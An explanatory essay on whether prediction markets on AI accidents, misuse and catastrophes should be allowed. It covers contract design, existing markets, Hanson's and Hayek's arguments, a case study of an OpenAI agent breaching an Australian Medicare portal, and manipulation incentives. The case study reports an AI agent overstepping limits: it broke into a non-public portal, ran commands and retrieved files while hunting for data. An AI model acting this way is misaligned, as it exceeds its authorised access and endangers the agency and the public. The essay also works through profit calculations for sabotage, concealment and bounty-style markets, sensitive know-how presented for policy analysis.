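# Should there be markets on AI accidents, misuse and catastrophes?

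## How a market on an AI incident would work

A prediction market is a venue where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Most of the trading today is on sports, but the same kind of contract could pay out when an AI system causes harm, is used to cause harm, or contributes to a disaster. People disagree about whether such contracts should exist, because the public might learn of a danger from the price, but the payout might reward somebody for bringing that danger about.

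### From a bet to a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running software or sending orders) knocks out a public service next year, and it trades at 8 cents. A buyer of 10,000 contracts pays $800. A seller puts up the other 92 cents per contract, or $9,200, so that the venue holds the full $10,000. If such an outage happens, the buyer collects the $10,000, a profit of $9,200. If not, the seller gets the $9,200 back and keeps the buyer's $800. Either of them can also get out before the year ends. For example, if a near miss pushes the price to 30 cents in March, the buyer can sell for $3,000 and make a profit of $2,200 even though no outage has happened.

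Traders turn the price into a probability by buying when it is below their own estimate and selling when it is above. A trader who puts the chance of the outage at *q* values the contract at *q* dollars, and expects to gain *q* − *p* on each one bought at price *p*. At a price of 8 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 15% expects to make 7 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up, while one who believes it is 3% expects to make 5 cents by selling, which pushes it down. The price stops moving when buying and selling balance, and onlookers read a price of 8 cents as "about 8%".

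The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives in the United States, gives much the same account in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June draft of its new rule on event contracts. It contrasts these markets with legal sports betting, where the betting company typically sets and adjusts the odds. Reading the price as a probability is only an approximation, since traders with more money move the price further, and people disagree about how good the approximation is for rare events.

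Traders in this market bet against each other, not against a house, so they can win only what other traders lose. To win a million dollars from a disaster, a buyer needs other people to stake a million dollars on it not happening. Who would do that? In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, Chernikova (2026) put a similar question about Kalshi, the largest US exchange for event contracts, to the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz. He said some institutions make markets, which means they offer both to buy and to sell and try to keep their books balanced. Others quote prices for parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things happen, and take the other side. Still others look for the mistakes of small traders, who tend to overpay for long shots. A contract on an AI disaster is a long shot, so if the public overpaid for it, the firms that look for such mistakes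 would have a reason to sell.

Some traders may also want to hedge. A hospital that would lose money in an outage might buy the contract as a kind of insurance, and an AI developer confident in its product might sell it. Such hedging happens on Kalshi, though nobody seems to know how much. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, told Chernikova that every trade it had arranged there was a hedge, ranging from $25,000 to $7 million. But the firm generally does not know what other positions its clients hold, so it cannot say how much loss the trades offset.

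### Who decides that it happened

When a contract ends, someone has to decide whether the event happened, using resolution criteria that define the event and the sources that prove it. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's blog column on prediction markets, describes a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out of power" as Iran's supreme leader. The criteria included his being prevented from fulfilling his duties, so on a literal reading, half an hour in a stuck elevator might have counted. Kalshi's own staff decide such cases, while its main rival, Polymarket, which was built on cryptocurrency, relies on a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) describes a CFTC rule of November 23 that will soon require US exchanges to report each contract's outcome, and the data source behind it, by noon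 on the next business day.

A small Polymarket contract shows why the source used to settle a market matters. It paid if ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had an outage by February 28, 2026, and it drew 187 traders and $71,000 of volume, according to Struct, a site with data on Polymarket's contracts. An incident counted as an outage if its log entry read "Partial/Full Outage" when somebody marked it as resolved, regardless of any earlier label. A person who controlled the label could therefore decide the bet without touching the service. That would be settlement manipulation, which means changing the report, measurement or ruling but not the event itself. Taking ChatGPT down in order to collect would be outcome manipulation. Defenses against one do little against the other; securing the servers, for example, does not stop anyone from editing the log.

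### Accidents, misuse and catastrophes

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system. In 2023 a warehouse robot crushed a man to death, according to some reports because its sensors had misidentified him as a box. An AI misuse event is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. In January 2025 a man used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and died in the incident. Traders on Manifold, a play-money site, discuss both cases under the market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, where they argue over what should count. An AI catastrophe is an accident or misuse event with very large losses, such as mass deaths.

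Accidents and misuse are harder to separate in a contract than in a definition. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a disaster counts if a human merely tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the human does the planning and uses the AI as a research assistant. The market's creator intends to cancel the bets for deepfakes and AI-written libel that fall somewhere in between. The market could therefore resolve differently for two identical attacks on a power grid, depending on chat logs that only the attacker and the AI company have seen.

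Four sample contracts will serve from here on. Each pays $1 if the event happens.

- **Contract A:** an AI agent unintentionally shuts down a public service for over 24 hours in 2027.
- **Contract B:** criminals use an AI model to shut down a US hospital network in 2027.
- **Contract C:** an event in which AI played a main part kills at least 1,000 people before 2030.
- **Contract D:** a government body publishes, by a set date, a finding that an AI system caused a serious breach.

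The two contracts differ in who could influence the result. Contract A is about an accident, so no one sets out to cause the event, but the people running the service are insiders who know things the public does not and have some control over the outcome. If the service has been down for 22 hours, an engineer who holds the contract has a reason to delay the repair. This is the mild form of moral hazard, in which someone does less to prevent a harm because they gain from it. In contract B, the criminals decide whether the event happens. They could buy the contract before attacking and collect the payout on top of any ransom.

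The event in Contract C is harder for one trader to cause, at least for money, but a dispute over the ruling looks more likely, since "a main part" is a matter of judgment and a thousand deaths would have many causes. Contract D pays if a report of a breach is published by the deadline. The breach itself may have happened long before anyone traded, and a person who has sold the contract gains if the report comes out even a week late, or never. So the temptation for officials and the company under investigation is to delay or conceal the report.

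### What people can already bet on

Markets on AI harm already exist, nearly all of them for play money. On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and users trade in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is the closest to contract A. It requires that the company be worth over $10 billion, that its own people switched the agent on, and that nobody intended the damage. A customer-service agent that permanently deletes an important database would qualify. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a higher bar. It requires over $100 million in damage during 2026, directly attributable to a system that acted outside its developers' intentions or evaded human oversight. It excludes misuse and harm from a system working as designed.

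Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* resembles contract C. It also partly resembles contract D, because an official report or an article in a major news outlet is enough to settle it. The market on $1 billion of losses values each death at $10 million, so a hundred deaths reach the threshold. No market closely matches contract B. The nearest is an entry in the list of 2025 incidents for another deadly crime planned with a language model, which stood at 66%.

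Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, rather than buying or selling. For its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, an event must cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage to count.

| Event | Site | Probability | Participants | Volume | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large company seriously damaged by its own AI agent in 2026 | Manifold | 21% | 7 | Ṁ922 | April 2026 |
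| AI loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | Manifold | 25% | 26 | Ṁ3,000 | May 2026 |
| AI incident costing $1 billion or 100 lives, by end of 2026 / 2027 / 2030 | Manifold | 25% / 45% / 71% | 71 | Ṁ5,068 | October 2025 |
| AI blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by end of 2035 | Manifold | 73% | 6 | Ṁ904 | February 2026 |
| AI malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | Metaculus | 80% | 136 | none | January 2025 |

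These markets are tiny. The total volume on a thousand deaths is less than the Ṁ1,000 that each new Manifold user receives. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, about harm that AI does within three days, had three traders and an expected toll of 142 (in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars), although they put 64% on a toll near zero. The 5% they gave to the top bracket accounts for nearly all of that figure. Another Manifold market is on which company's AI system will be responsible if one is responsible for the deaths of at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. The market's author decides the answer, and cancels the bets if no such event occurs. A handful of people trading tokens have little to gain by causing harm and little reason to look for information, so these markets are weak evidence about whether real money would encourage either.

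Real-money venues have covered only peripheral questions. Besides the ChatGPT outage contract, Polymarket has one on whether a US prosecutor will charge an AI with a crime. Under the terms in Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?*, the charge must be against the AI itself, not the company behind it, and the contract resolves mainly on official US government information. Like contract D, it pays out on a government action. *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) introduced a regulated market on AI's impact on people and businesses, which the payments news site PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com announced in August 2026.

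Kalshi seems to have no contract that pays on harm done by an AI system. The closest it has to contract A is a set of contracts on flight cancellations. Fortune (2026) reported that when these made the news in July, skeptics warned that airport workers might collude to cancel a flight, or that criminals might phone in fake threats. Kalshi bars insiders from betting on these contracts, and hoaxes against air travel carry stiff criminal penalties, so it is unclear how serious the risk is. The nearest precedent for a market on a catastrophe is Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation, which shows that at least some people will bet on mass death when a venue lets them. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the contract drew close to a million dollars within hours before the company took it off the site.

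Prediction markets already attract a lot of money. Trading on federally registered ones exceeded $25 billion in 2025, by the CFTC's count. In April 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket together handled nearly $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). Gayed cites industry data showing that the US monthly total had reached $120.73 billion by October, with $98.15 billion of it on Kalshi. These figures may overstate the money at stake, because they often count every contract at its $1 face value, as Puresource News explains of Pew's analysis. Counted that way, the $800 purchase described earlier would be recorded as $10,000. Most of the trading is also on other subjects. Chernikova found that sports and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the month to November 20, and *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*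 (Radde, 2026) reports that even the midterm elections drew only $2.7 billion across the two platforms. Still, institutions other than market makers traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $622.7 million in April, and a very small part of that would be enough to put serious sums at stake in a thinly traded market on AI accidents.

Some people would allow markets on AI incidents because they expect the value of early public warnings to outweigh the harm from occasional attempts to profit from an incident. Others would ban them because of moral hazard, which Professor Chad Lee-Stronach explains in Northeastern University's *Elections, death, war* as bets having "a causal effect on the world". A third group thinks regulators should judge each contract by its terms. US law has roughly followed this approach since the CFTC's final rule of December 4, 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC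 Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes a public-interest review with no automatic ban, even for contracts on terrorism or crime. Others would redesign the contracts so that no holder can profit by causing harm.

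## The case for allowing these markets

Supporters of markets on AI incidents start from four premises: knowledge of the danger is scattered among many people, some of whom hide it; people reveal what they know when they can earn money by being right; somebody who can act then sees the warning in a public price; and this prevents more harm than the payouts encourage. Supporters also argue that people whom AI incidents could harm need a way to hedge. They add that people can already profit in the stock market when a company suffers a disaster, so a small market in event contracts would hardly add to the temptation to cause one.

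### Scattered and hidden knowledge

The premise that knowledge is scattered goes back to Hayek's argument against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) held that no planner could gather all the facts a good plan needs, because they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, for example, but nobody can turn such facts into statistics in time to use them. Prices let people adjust to facts they don't know. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

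Knowledge about AI accidents and misuse seems similarly scattered. An engineer at an AI company may know that agents in training have live access to the internet, and a hospital contractor may know that nobody has patched the server that schedules operations. Neither knows enough to write a report on the risk, and both may have reasons to keep quiet. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects that a government agency would struggle to find out what developers know about their own systems, and that developers would understate the danger if the amount they had to pay depended on it.

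Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, where he thought a group of well-chosen experts may be in the best position. How a model will behave in untested conditions is partly a scientific question, which is a reason to ask a panel of researchers instead. But Hayek added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Supporters can also argue that traders read expert reports too. If a panel reliably beat the market, anyone could make money by trading on its estimates, which would move the price toward them.

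A more awkward difference is that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce, while people trying to prevent an accident usually need to know the cause. If contract A, on a 24-hour outage of a public service, rose from 8 cents to 30, a water company could infer that an outage had become more likely, but not which of its agents to switch off. Supporters would list narrower contracts, by industry or by developer, so that differences in price could show where the risk comes from. But each would have fewer traders, and some of the broad questions on Manifold already have only six or seven.

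### Paying people to be right

Reason (2003) stated the second premise when it argued that the prospect of profit can bring out "dispersed and hidden information". The economist Robin Hanson had worked out the details years earlier. His *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed "idea futures", markets on disputed scientific questions, and illustrated them with a story about a food company that wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. The company's usual method is to pay for rival studies until the public loses track. With a market on the question, it also has to bet against the evidence to hold the price down. Its own employees know it is bluffing, so they can bet anonymously on the other side and take its money. An AI developer playing down a fault in its agent would face the same problem.

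Another of Hanson's stories shows how a market could pay for research. A laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of a subatomic particle, quietly bets on the result, publishes it, and sells its bets once everyone else accepts it, for a gain of $400,000. A security firm could do the same with AI agents. Suppose it spends $30,000 on tests and finds that a popular agent will shut down a water system after misreading a common error message. It buys 200,000 of contract A at an average of 10 cents, publishes the finding, and sells at 35 cents. The contracts cost $20,000 and sell for $70,000, so the firm makes a profit of $20,000 after paying for the tests.

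The firm has to sell its contracts before the water companies act on its report, because fixing the fault makes the outage less likely and the price falls back. It would also earn nothing from the market if it only told the companies privately. Supporters can reply that the firm doesn't need the outage to happen, since it can sell at a profit as soon as other traders believe the evidence. That is true if the market has enough buyers for the firm to sell 200,000 contracts in an afternoon. If there are too few buyers, the firm cannot sell them and is better off if nobody fixes the fault.

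Salon's Scott Rosenberg questioned whether the people with the most dangerous knowledge would trade at all in the terrorism market that the Pentagon cancelled in 2003. DefenseTech's *A Case for Terror Futures?* quotes his objection that a terrorist might stay away for fear that the American designers had built in a way to trace the bets, or might place decoy bets to mislead the people watching the price. Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones* (2003) quotes Hanson's answer that attackers who trade for profit are selling their plans, much as a paid informant does. The answer to the worry about decoys is the same as in the food company example. A trader who holds a price down by betting against the truth loses money to everyone who suspects it, with no obvious limit.

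Both replies assume a busy market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, point out that a price can be the best available forecast even if some traders are irrational. Supporters also cite election markets, which Hanson says have done better than polls. But in a market with only a couple of dozen traders, a decoy bet of a few hundred dollars might distort the price for weeks before anyone bothered to correct it.

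Hanson's original defence also doesn't fully apply to AI. On insider trading, he wrote that "nature has no insiders or employees". That is reasonable for a market on the mass of a particle, but AI companies have many insiders and employees. Supporters have to decide whether they want those employees to trade.

### What a contract could have revealed about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent had been asked how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public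 part of the portal, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It shows who could have traded on the breach and when.

| Period in 2026 | Who knew | What could have moved a price |
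| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to early August | Apparently nobody | General worries about agents with internet access |
| 12 August (at the latest) to 10 September | OpenAI's security team | Trades or leaks by OpenAI staff |
| 11 to 18 September | Also staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Trades or leaks by officials |
| From about 19 September | Also the prime minister's office and other agencies, and soon the public | Official statements and news reports |

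Suppose that in May an exchange had opened a version of contract D at 10 cents, paying $1 if an Australian government body confirmed by the end of the year that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems. Nobody could have traded on the breach itself until August, but OpenAI engineers who knew how much freedom the agents had in training might have thought 10 cents too low. In July, another incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, led OpenAI to review its earlier training runs. Outsiders who heard about it could have guessed that there were more cases to find. Their trades and the engineers' might have raised the price to 20 cents, giving agencies a reason, though a vague one, to check their public websites.

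In this example, supporters' case is strongest for the four weeks from 12 August, when the company knew about the breach and Australia did not. An employee who put the chance of official confirmation at 90% would have expected to make 70 cents on every contract bought at 20 cents. The employee would then also have had a reason to tip off the agency or a journalist, because the contract pays only once the government confirms the breach. If such buying had raised the price to 60 cents, Services Australia could have searched its June server logs, and the government's cyber experts could have asked the AI companies directly whether they had anything to report.

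Early that September Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles later said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. With the contract at 60 cents, Marles would have had a reason to raise the subject. OpenAI's managers could also have seen the price and concluded that there was no point in waiting any longer.

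A warning in mid-August would not have stopped the agent, but it might have led to the hole in the portal being closed about four weeks sooner. The hole was still there in mid-September, twelve weeks after the breach, and criminals could have found it too. The warning would have been more valuable if OpenAI had stayed silent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Without that email, a few trades by one employee might have been the only public sign of the breach.

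However, all this depends on an employee breaking a confidence for money, and probably not much money. A thousand contracts at an expected 70 cents each come to $700, and few people at OpenAI would risk their jobs for that. Also, nobody could have identified the portal from the price. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would have solved both problems. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within three days, Services Australia would have had the details by 15 August. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it.

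Supporters can answer that a reporting law covers only what a company has found and is willing to admit, and that companies make mistakes. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, yet the statement that Gibson quotes lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Kwon said the company had held back because it wanted to understand more facts first. Many such delays probably begin this way, and a market doesn't have to wait until the company feels ready. Even so, a reporting law looks like the better tool for this breach, with a market at most as a backup for cases that companies miss or hide.

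### Hedging against AI incidents

Some people would want these contracts as insurance, even if nobody learned anything from the price. When an AI agent takes down a hospital's booking system, the hospital loses money, and so do the suppliers and patients who depend on it. They can sue the developer, but a lawsuit is slow and the developer may not be able to pay. Trout argues that in a large enough disaster, neither the companies responsible nor their insurers could cover the losses. An event contract avoids some of these problems because the seller's money is already at the exchange and the buyer collects without proving fault or even loss. Hanson also expected companies to use idea futures to insure against technological risk.

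These contracts can be poor hedges because the event that triggers payment may not match the buyer's loss. Suppose contract B, on criminals using AI to shut down any US hospital network, trades at 30 cents per $1 of payout because there are so many networks to attack. A hospital that would lose $2 million in such an attack would have to pay $600,000 for full cover. If its own chance of being hit is 0.5%, fairly priced insurance would cost $10,000 plus the insurer's expenses. Most of the extra $590,000 buys a bet on attacks against other hospitals. A contract on that one hospital would be a much better hedge, but it would also be much more profitable for anyone who bought it and then attacked the hospital.

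Winners of contracts on very large catastrophes might also be unable to collect. Hanson conceded that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying most of civilization, partly because they could not trust the banks to survive it, even though many would like the insurance. Contract C's threshold of a thousand deaths is far lower, so a winner could probably still collect. For disasters that private insurers cannot cover, Trout instead proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers pay the government a fee based on their risk. The risk estimates would come from a survey that rewards experts, including the developers, for honest answers.

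Trout's argument is theoretical and gives no figures on which AI losses insurers now refuse to cover. The case for hedging depends heavily on those figures, because a hospital that can buy an ordinary policy against AI failures has little use for a contract that matches its losses so poorly. Brokers report some hedging on Kalshi, but that is not evidence of demand for contracts on AI harm.

### Does the harm avoided exceed the harm induced?

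Nobody has measured how many incidents these markets would prevent or cause, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that twenty outages like the one in contract A happen each year, that the price gives useful warning before one in ten of them, and that somebody manages to prevent one in four of those. The market then prevents 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 outages a year. If all outages are equally bad, it does more good than harm as long as it causes fewer than one extra outage every two years. For a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year, the same rates of warning and prevention reduce the yearly risk by only 1 in 4,000. The market would lose that benefit if the payout added a 1-in-4,000 chance per year that somebody causes the catastrophe.

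Opponents think these markets could induce many harms. Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007) quotes an interview in which the economist Kip Viscusi objected to a market on terrorist attacks because people "may have an incentive to launch a terrorist attack" and collect on their bets. The post replies that Viscusi is worrying without looking at the evidence, and that ordinary financial markets offer an easier way to profit from terrorism. Hanson had made the same comparison in 1990. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Anyone can short the company that makes the painkiller Tylenol and then poison a few packets. Hanson did not think this possibility justified closing the stock market.

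Put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, can return more per dollar than an event contract. Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $100, and the right to sell one at $80 costs 50 cents. If an incident drives the shares down to $60, that option is worth $20, or forty times what it cost. Contract A, bought at 8 cents, pays only twelve and a half times the stake. For a large company, there is also much more money to bet against, so a saboteur could win more without attracting attention. On this view, an event market with a few thousand dollars in it adds almost nothing to existing temptations.

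But this works only for harm that lowers a share price. The Medicare portal belongs to a government, and nobody can short a government agency or a charity hospital. Even a listed company's shares move for many other reasons, and a breach of a statistics website might not move them at all. An event contract's payout depends only on whether the event it describes happens, so supporters expect to learn more about AI risk from event contracts than from share prices. For the same reason, the contracts would let people profit from some kinds of harm that they can't profit from in the stock market today.

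Supporters of these markets usually propose limiting the stakes. Twenty-five scholars, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, signed the best-known appeal for looser rules, *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007). They argued that these markets could substantially improve decisions in business and government, and urged US regulators to create a legal safe harbor for "certain types of small stakes markets", which would not include million-dollar bets on disasters. Hanson also accepted that a rule might limit who can hold how much on the rare question where the risk of harm seems particularly high.

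Yet small stakes also weaken the incentive to reveal anything, as the $700 in the Medicare example shows. The best reply is that revealing a secret is usually easier and less risky than committing a crime. An employee who already knows about a breach only has to place a trade, while an attacker has to plan and carry out the attack and risk prison. Some stakes should therefore be large enough to attract the employee but too small to make an attack worthwhile. This seems plausible for contract B but less so for contract A, where an engineer can cause the payout just by working slowly. Delaying a repair may be no riskier than trading on a secret, so a limit low enough to remove the temptation to delay would probably also deter informed employees.

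## The case for banning them

People who want to ban markets on AI incidents make two separate arguments. The incentive argument is that a contract that pays when harm happens gives its holders a reason to cause that harm. The moral argument is that profiting from strangers' disasters is wrong even if the bet causes none, so proof that no trader would act on the incentive would not refute it.

### Four ways to profit wrongly

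A trader can profit by causing an incident, failing to prevent it, concealing it, or manipulating the settlement. Sellers of the contract profit from concealment because they hold the "no" side. Which traders could do each of these things depends on the contract.

| Contract | Cause it | Fail to prevent it | Conceal it (holding "no") | Manipulate the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: AI agent accidentally shuts down a public service for over 24 hours | An employee who gives the agent too much access | The engineer repairing the service | Managers who blame a power cut | Whoever logs when the service came back |
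| B: criminals use AI to shut down a hospital network | The criminals | Hospital or AI company staff who notice the preparations | An AI company that keeps quiet about the chat logs | Criminals who fake chat logs |
| C: AI plays a main part in 1,000 deaths | Terrorists or a hostile state | Safety staff or regulators who ignore a warning | A government that plays down AI's part | Whoever rules on what "a main part" means |
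| D: a government body publishes a finding that AI caused a serious breach | Anyone who can get an AI system to break in somewhere | Security staff who leave a known hole open | The company under investigation | Officials who choose the wording and the date |

Contract A pays only if nobody intended the outage, so a saboteur has to make it look like an accident. If that works, investigators will blame a fault in the agent for what was really sabotage, and the people trying to make agents safer will draw the wrong conclusions. Under Contract B, a gang that used no AI could fake AI involvement by publishing invented chat logs after its attack, and collect.

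Settlement manipulation mostly hurts other traders, though a false ruling that AI had killed a thousand people would also mislead everyone else. It can also pay very well. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes and identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in two months, apparently by pushing the Bitcoin price in the last seconds before settlement.

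Supporters can point out that every buyer needs a seller, so as much money depends on the harm not happening as on it happening. An engineer at the water company who has sold contract A, for example, has a reason to keep the water running. But most sellers are probably trading firms that can't prevent an outage because they have no access to the water company's systems, while a buyer who wants to cause one can pick a contract on something they are able to disrupt. A seller who does have access can also profit by hiding an incident instead of preventing it, and hiding it may be easier.

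### When causing harm would pay

Suppose a trader holds *N* contracts, each paying $1, and can raise the probability of the event by *d*. Doing so is worth *N* × *d* dollars on average. It pays if

*N* × *d* > *c* + *s* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of the act, *s* is the chance of getting caught, and *F* is the punishment, measured as the sum the trader would pay to avoid it. A conscience counts as part of the cost.

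If contract C, on a thousand deaths, is priced at 2 cents, a terrorist with $10,000 could buy 500,000 contracts. If an attack raises the probability from 2% to 60%, *d* is 0.58 and the attack is worth $290,000 before the costs of carrying it out. This is the expected payout of $300,000 (a 60% chance of $500,000) minus the $10,000 the terrorist paid for the contracts.

To kill a thousand people for $290,000, someone who expected a 50% chance of life in prison would have to value avoiding that sentence at less than $580,000, even if the attack cost nothing. Most people would refuse at any price. Opponents can reply that the market is open to everybody, so one exception is enough. People who already plan an attack for other reasons have accepted the risk of prison, so the payout wouldn't change their minds, but it could finance another attack. Apart from that, the contract makes an attack more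 likely only if somebody is almost willing to carry one out and the money persuades them. There are probably very few such people, but nobody knows how many.

A saboteur gains the most per dollar staked when contracts are cheap, and contracts on catastrophes are usually cheap because traders consider those events unlikely. A stake of *S* dollars at price *p* buys *S*/*p* contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens, so raising its probability by *d* raises the expected payout by *S* × *d*/*p*. A $10,000 stake buys 500,000 contracts at 2 cents but only 20,000 at 50 cents. Making the event certain would therefore gain the saboteur $490,000 at 2 cents and $10,000 at 50 cents.

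The Bitcoin contracts suggest that manipulators target long shots. Dai and colleagues found that when traders gave one side at least a 90% chance just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when somebody pushed the Bitcoin price against it. However, moving a price for ten seconds is much easier than causing a disaster, and the people who did it faced little risk of prison.

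The $290,000 gain also depends on somebody selling half a million contracts at 2 cents. The sellers would have to put up 98 cents on each, or $490,000, and leave it at the exchange for up to three years to earn $10,000. That is a return of about 2%, so few would bother unless the exchange paid interest on their deposits. More realistically, sellers might offer 50,000 contracts at 2 cents, another 50,000 at 5 cents, and many more at 10 cents. The terrorist's $10,000 would then buy 165,000 contracts. Once the attack had become 60% likely, these would pay $99,000 on average, for a gain of $89,000, less than a third of $290,000. The purchase would also have raised the price of a mass-death contract fivefold, which might alert the police.

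Contract C also offers a legal way to profit from raising the risk. A fund that bought $1 million of it at 2 cents would hold 50 million contracts and gain $500,000 from every percentage point added to the risk. A purchase that large seems far-fetched for now, because sellers would need to stake $49 million against it. But the fund could lobby against AI safety laws without breaking any rule, so it would expect no punishment.

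Manipulating Contract A takes much less money. Suppose an engineer has bought 5,000 contracts at 8 cents each, for $400, and the service has been down for 22 hours. If the engineer works normally, there is a 50% chance that the outage will pass the 24-hour mark. Working slowly raises that chance to 95%, which increases the expected payout by 5,000 × $0.45 = $2,250. If there is a 1% chance that the employer finds out and the engineer loses a job worth $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. Working slowly is therefore profitable on average for an engineer who holds more than about 2,200 contracts, and that many would cost less than $180.

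A limit of a few hundred dollars per person would make mass murder pointless as an investment, but it would not stop this engineer. The delay would also be very hard to detect, since people work slowly for many reasons.

People holding "no", by contrast, gain most from concealment when the price is high, which is when the public is most confident that an official finding is coming. Suppose contract D, which pays out on an official finding of a breach, trades at 90 cents after a leak. Someone who sells 10,000 contracts risks only $1,000 and keeps $9,000 if the report misses its deadline. An official with that position who can raise the chance of a late report from 10% to 80%, for example by asking for one more legal review, gains $7,000 on average.

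### When the traders decide the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a game in which two traders, Alice and Bob, together decide the outcome they bet on. Each starts with a private hint about the right answer. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and both vote. The contract pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split, and nothing if both vote no. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly. For contract A, Alice and Bob could be two engineers who each "vote" for a longer outage by working slowly.

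Once Alice has bet, she always votes for the side she bet on, whatever her hint was. If Bob trades, he votes based on the price she left him and ignores his own hint. The price starts at 50 cents. In one version of the game, if Alice raises it to 75 cents or less, Bob makes the most money by pushing it to $1 and voting yes with her. If she pushes it above 75 cents, too little profit is left on that side, so he brings the price back to 50 cents and votes no.

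Alice can work this out in advance. If she expects Bob to trade and to lean towards yes, she stops at exactly 75 cents, which leaves enough profit for both of them, so they collude without communicating. An onlooker who sees 75 cents learns very little except which way Alice expects Bob to lean, because she would have chosen the same price whether her evidence was strong or weak.

If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to guess his honest vote, and her price becomes a genuine forecast. But in an example where Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's hint is yes, the two collude once he has more than about a 5% chance of trading.

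Even Alice's genuine forecast isn't very reassuring, because her price is accurate partly because she votes to make her bet pay. A market on outages could likewise have an excellent forecasting record while its traders were causing some of the outages. Anyone who defends these markets by citing their accuracy would have to rule this out.

The game leaves out most of what restrains real people. Players face no penalty for voting dishonestly, and nobody investigates. Alice and Bob trade against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and covers its losses with a sponsor's money, so both of them can profit. Without a sponsor, they could both profit only if other traders lost money. Chakraborty and Das present the two-player game as a way to study the worst case. It fits a repair crew or a small committee of officials fairly well, but it hardly applies to a disaster that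 kills a thousand people.

### Many small bets, one large bounty

In *Assassination Politics*, the American libertarian Jim Bell (1997) described a market intended to get people killed. An organisation would collect anonymous donations and pay them to whoever correctly predicted the date of a named official's death. Each predictor would pay a fee, to discourage random guessing. The killer would be the person most likely to know the date. Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave $1, the bounty would be $250,000.

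Donors don't have to hire a killer or know who collects the money. In *Cryptology, Digital Assassination and the Terrorism Futures Markets*, Sukumaran (2004) notes that the reward would be due even if the official died of natural causes. Bell used this to argue that the donors would be guilty of nothing, since they only offered a prize for a correct prediction. He hoped the threat would make government office too dangerous to hold and eventually bring down governments altogether.

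Opponents worry that an ordinary event contract could become the same kind of bounty without anyone designing it that way. Suppose 250,000 people each sell one unit of contract C at 2 cents. Together they put up $245,000, which goes to the buyers if a thousand people die. A few sellers might want the disaster and be happy to lose. Nearly all the others would think it won't happen, but their money would still add to the bounty.

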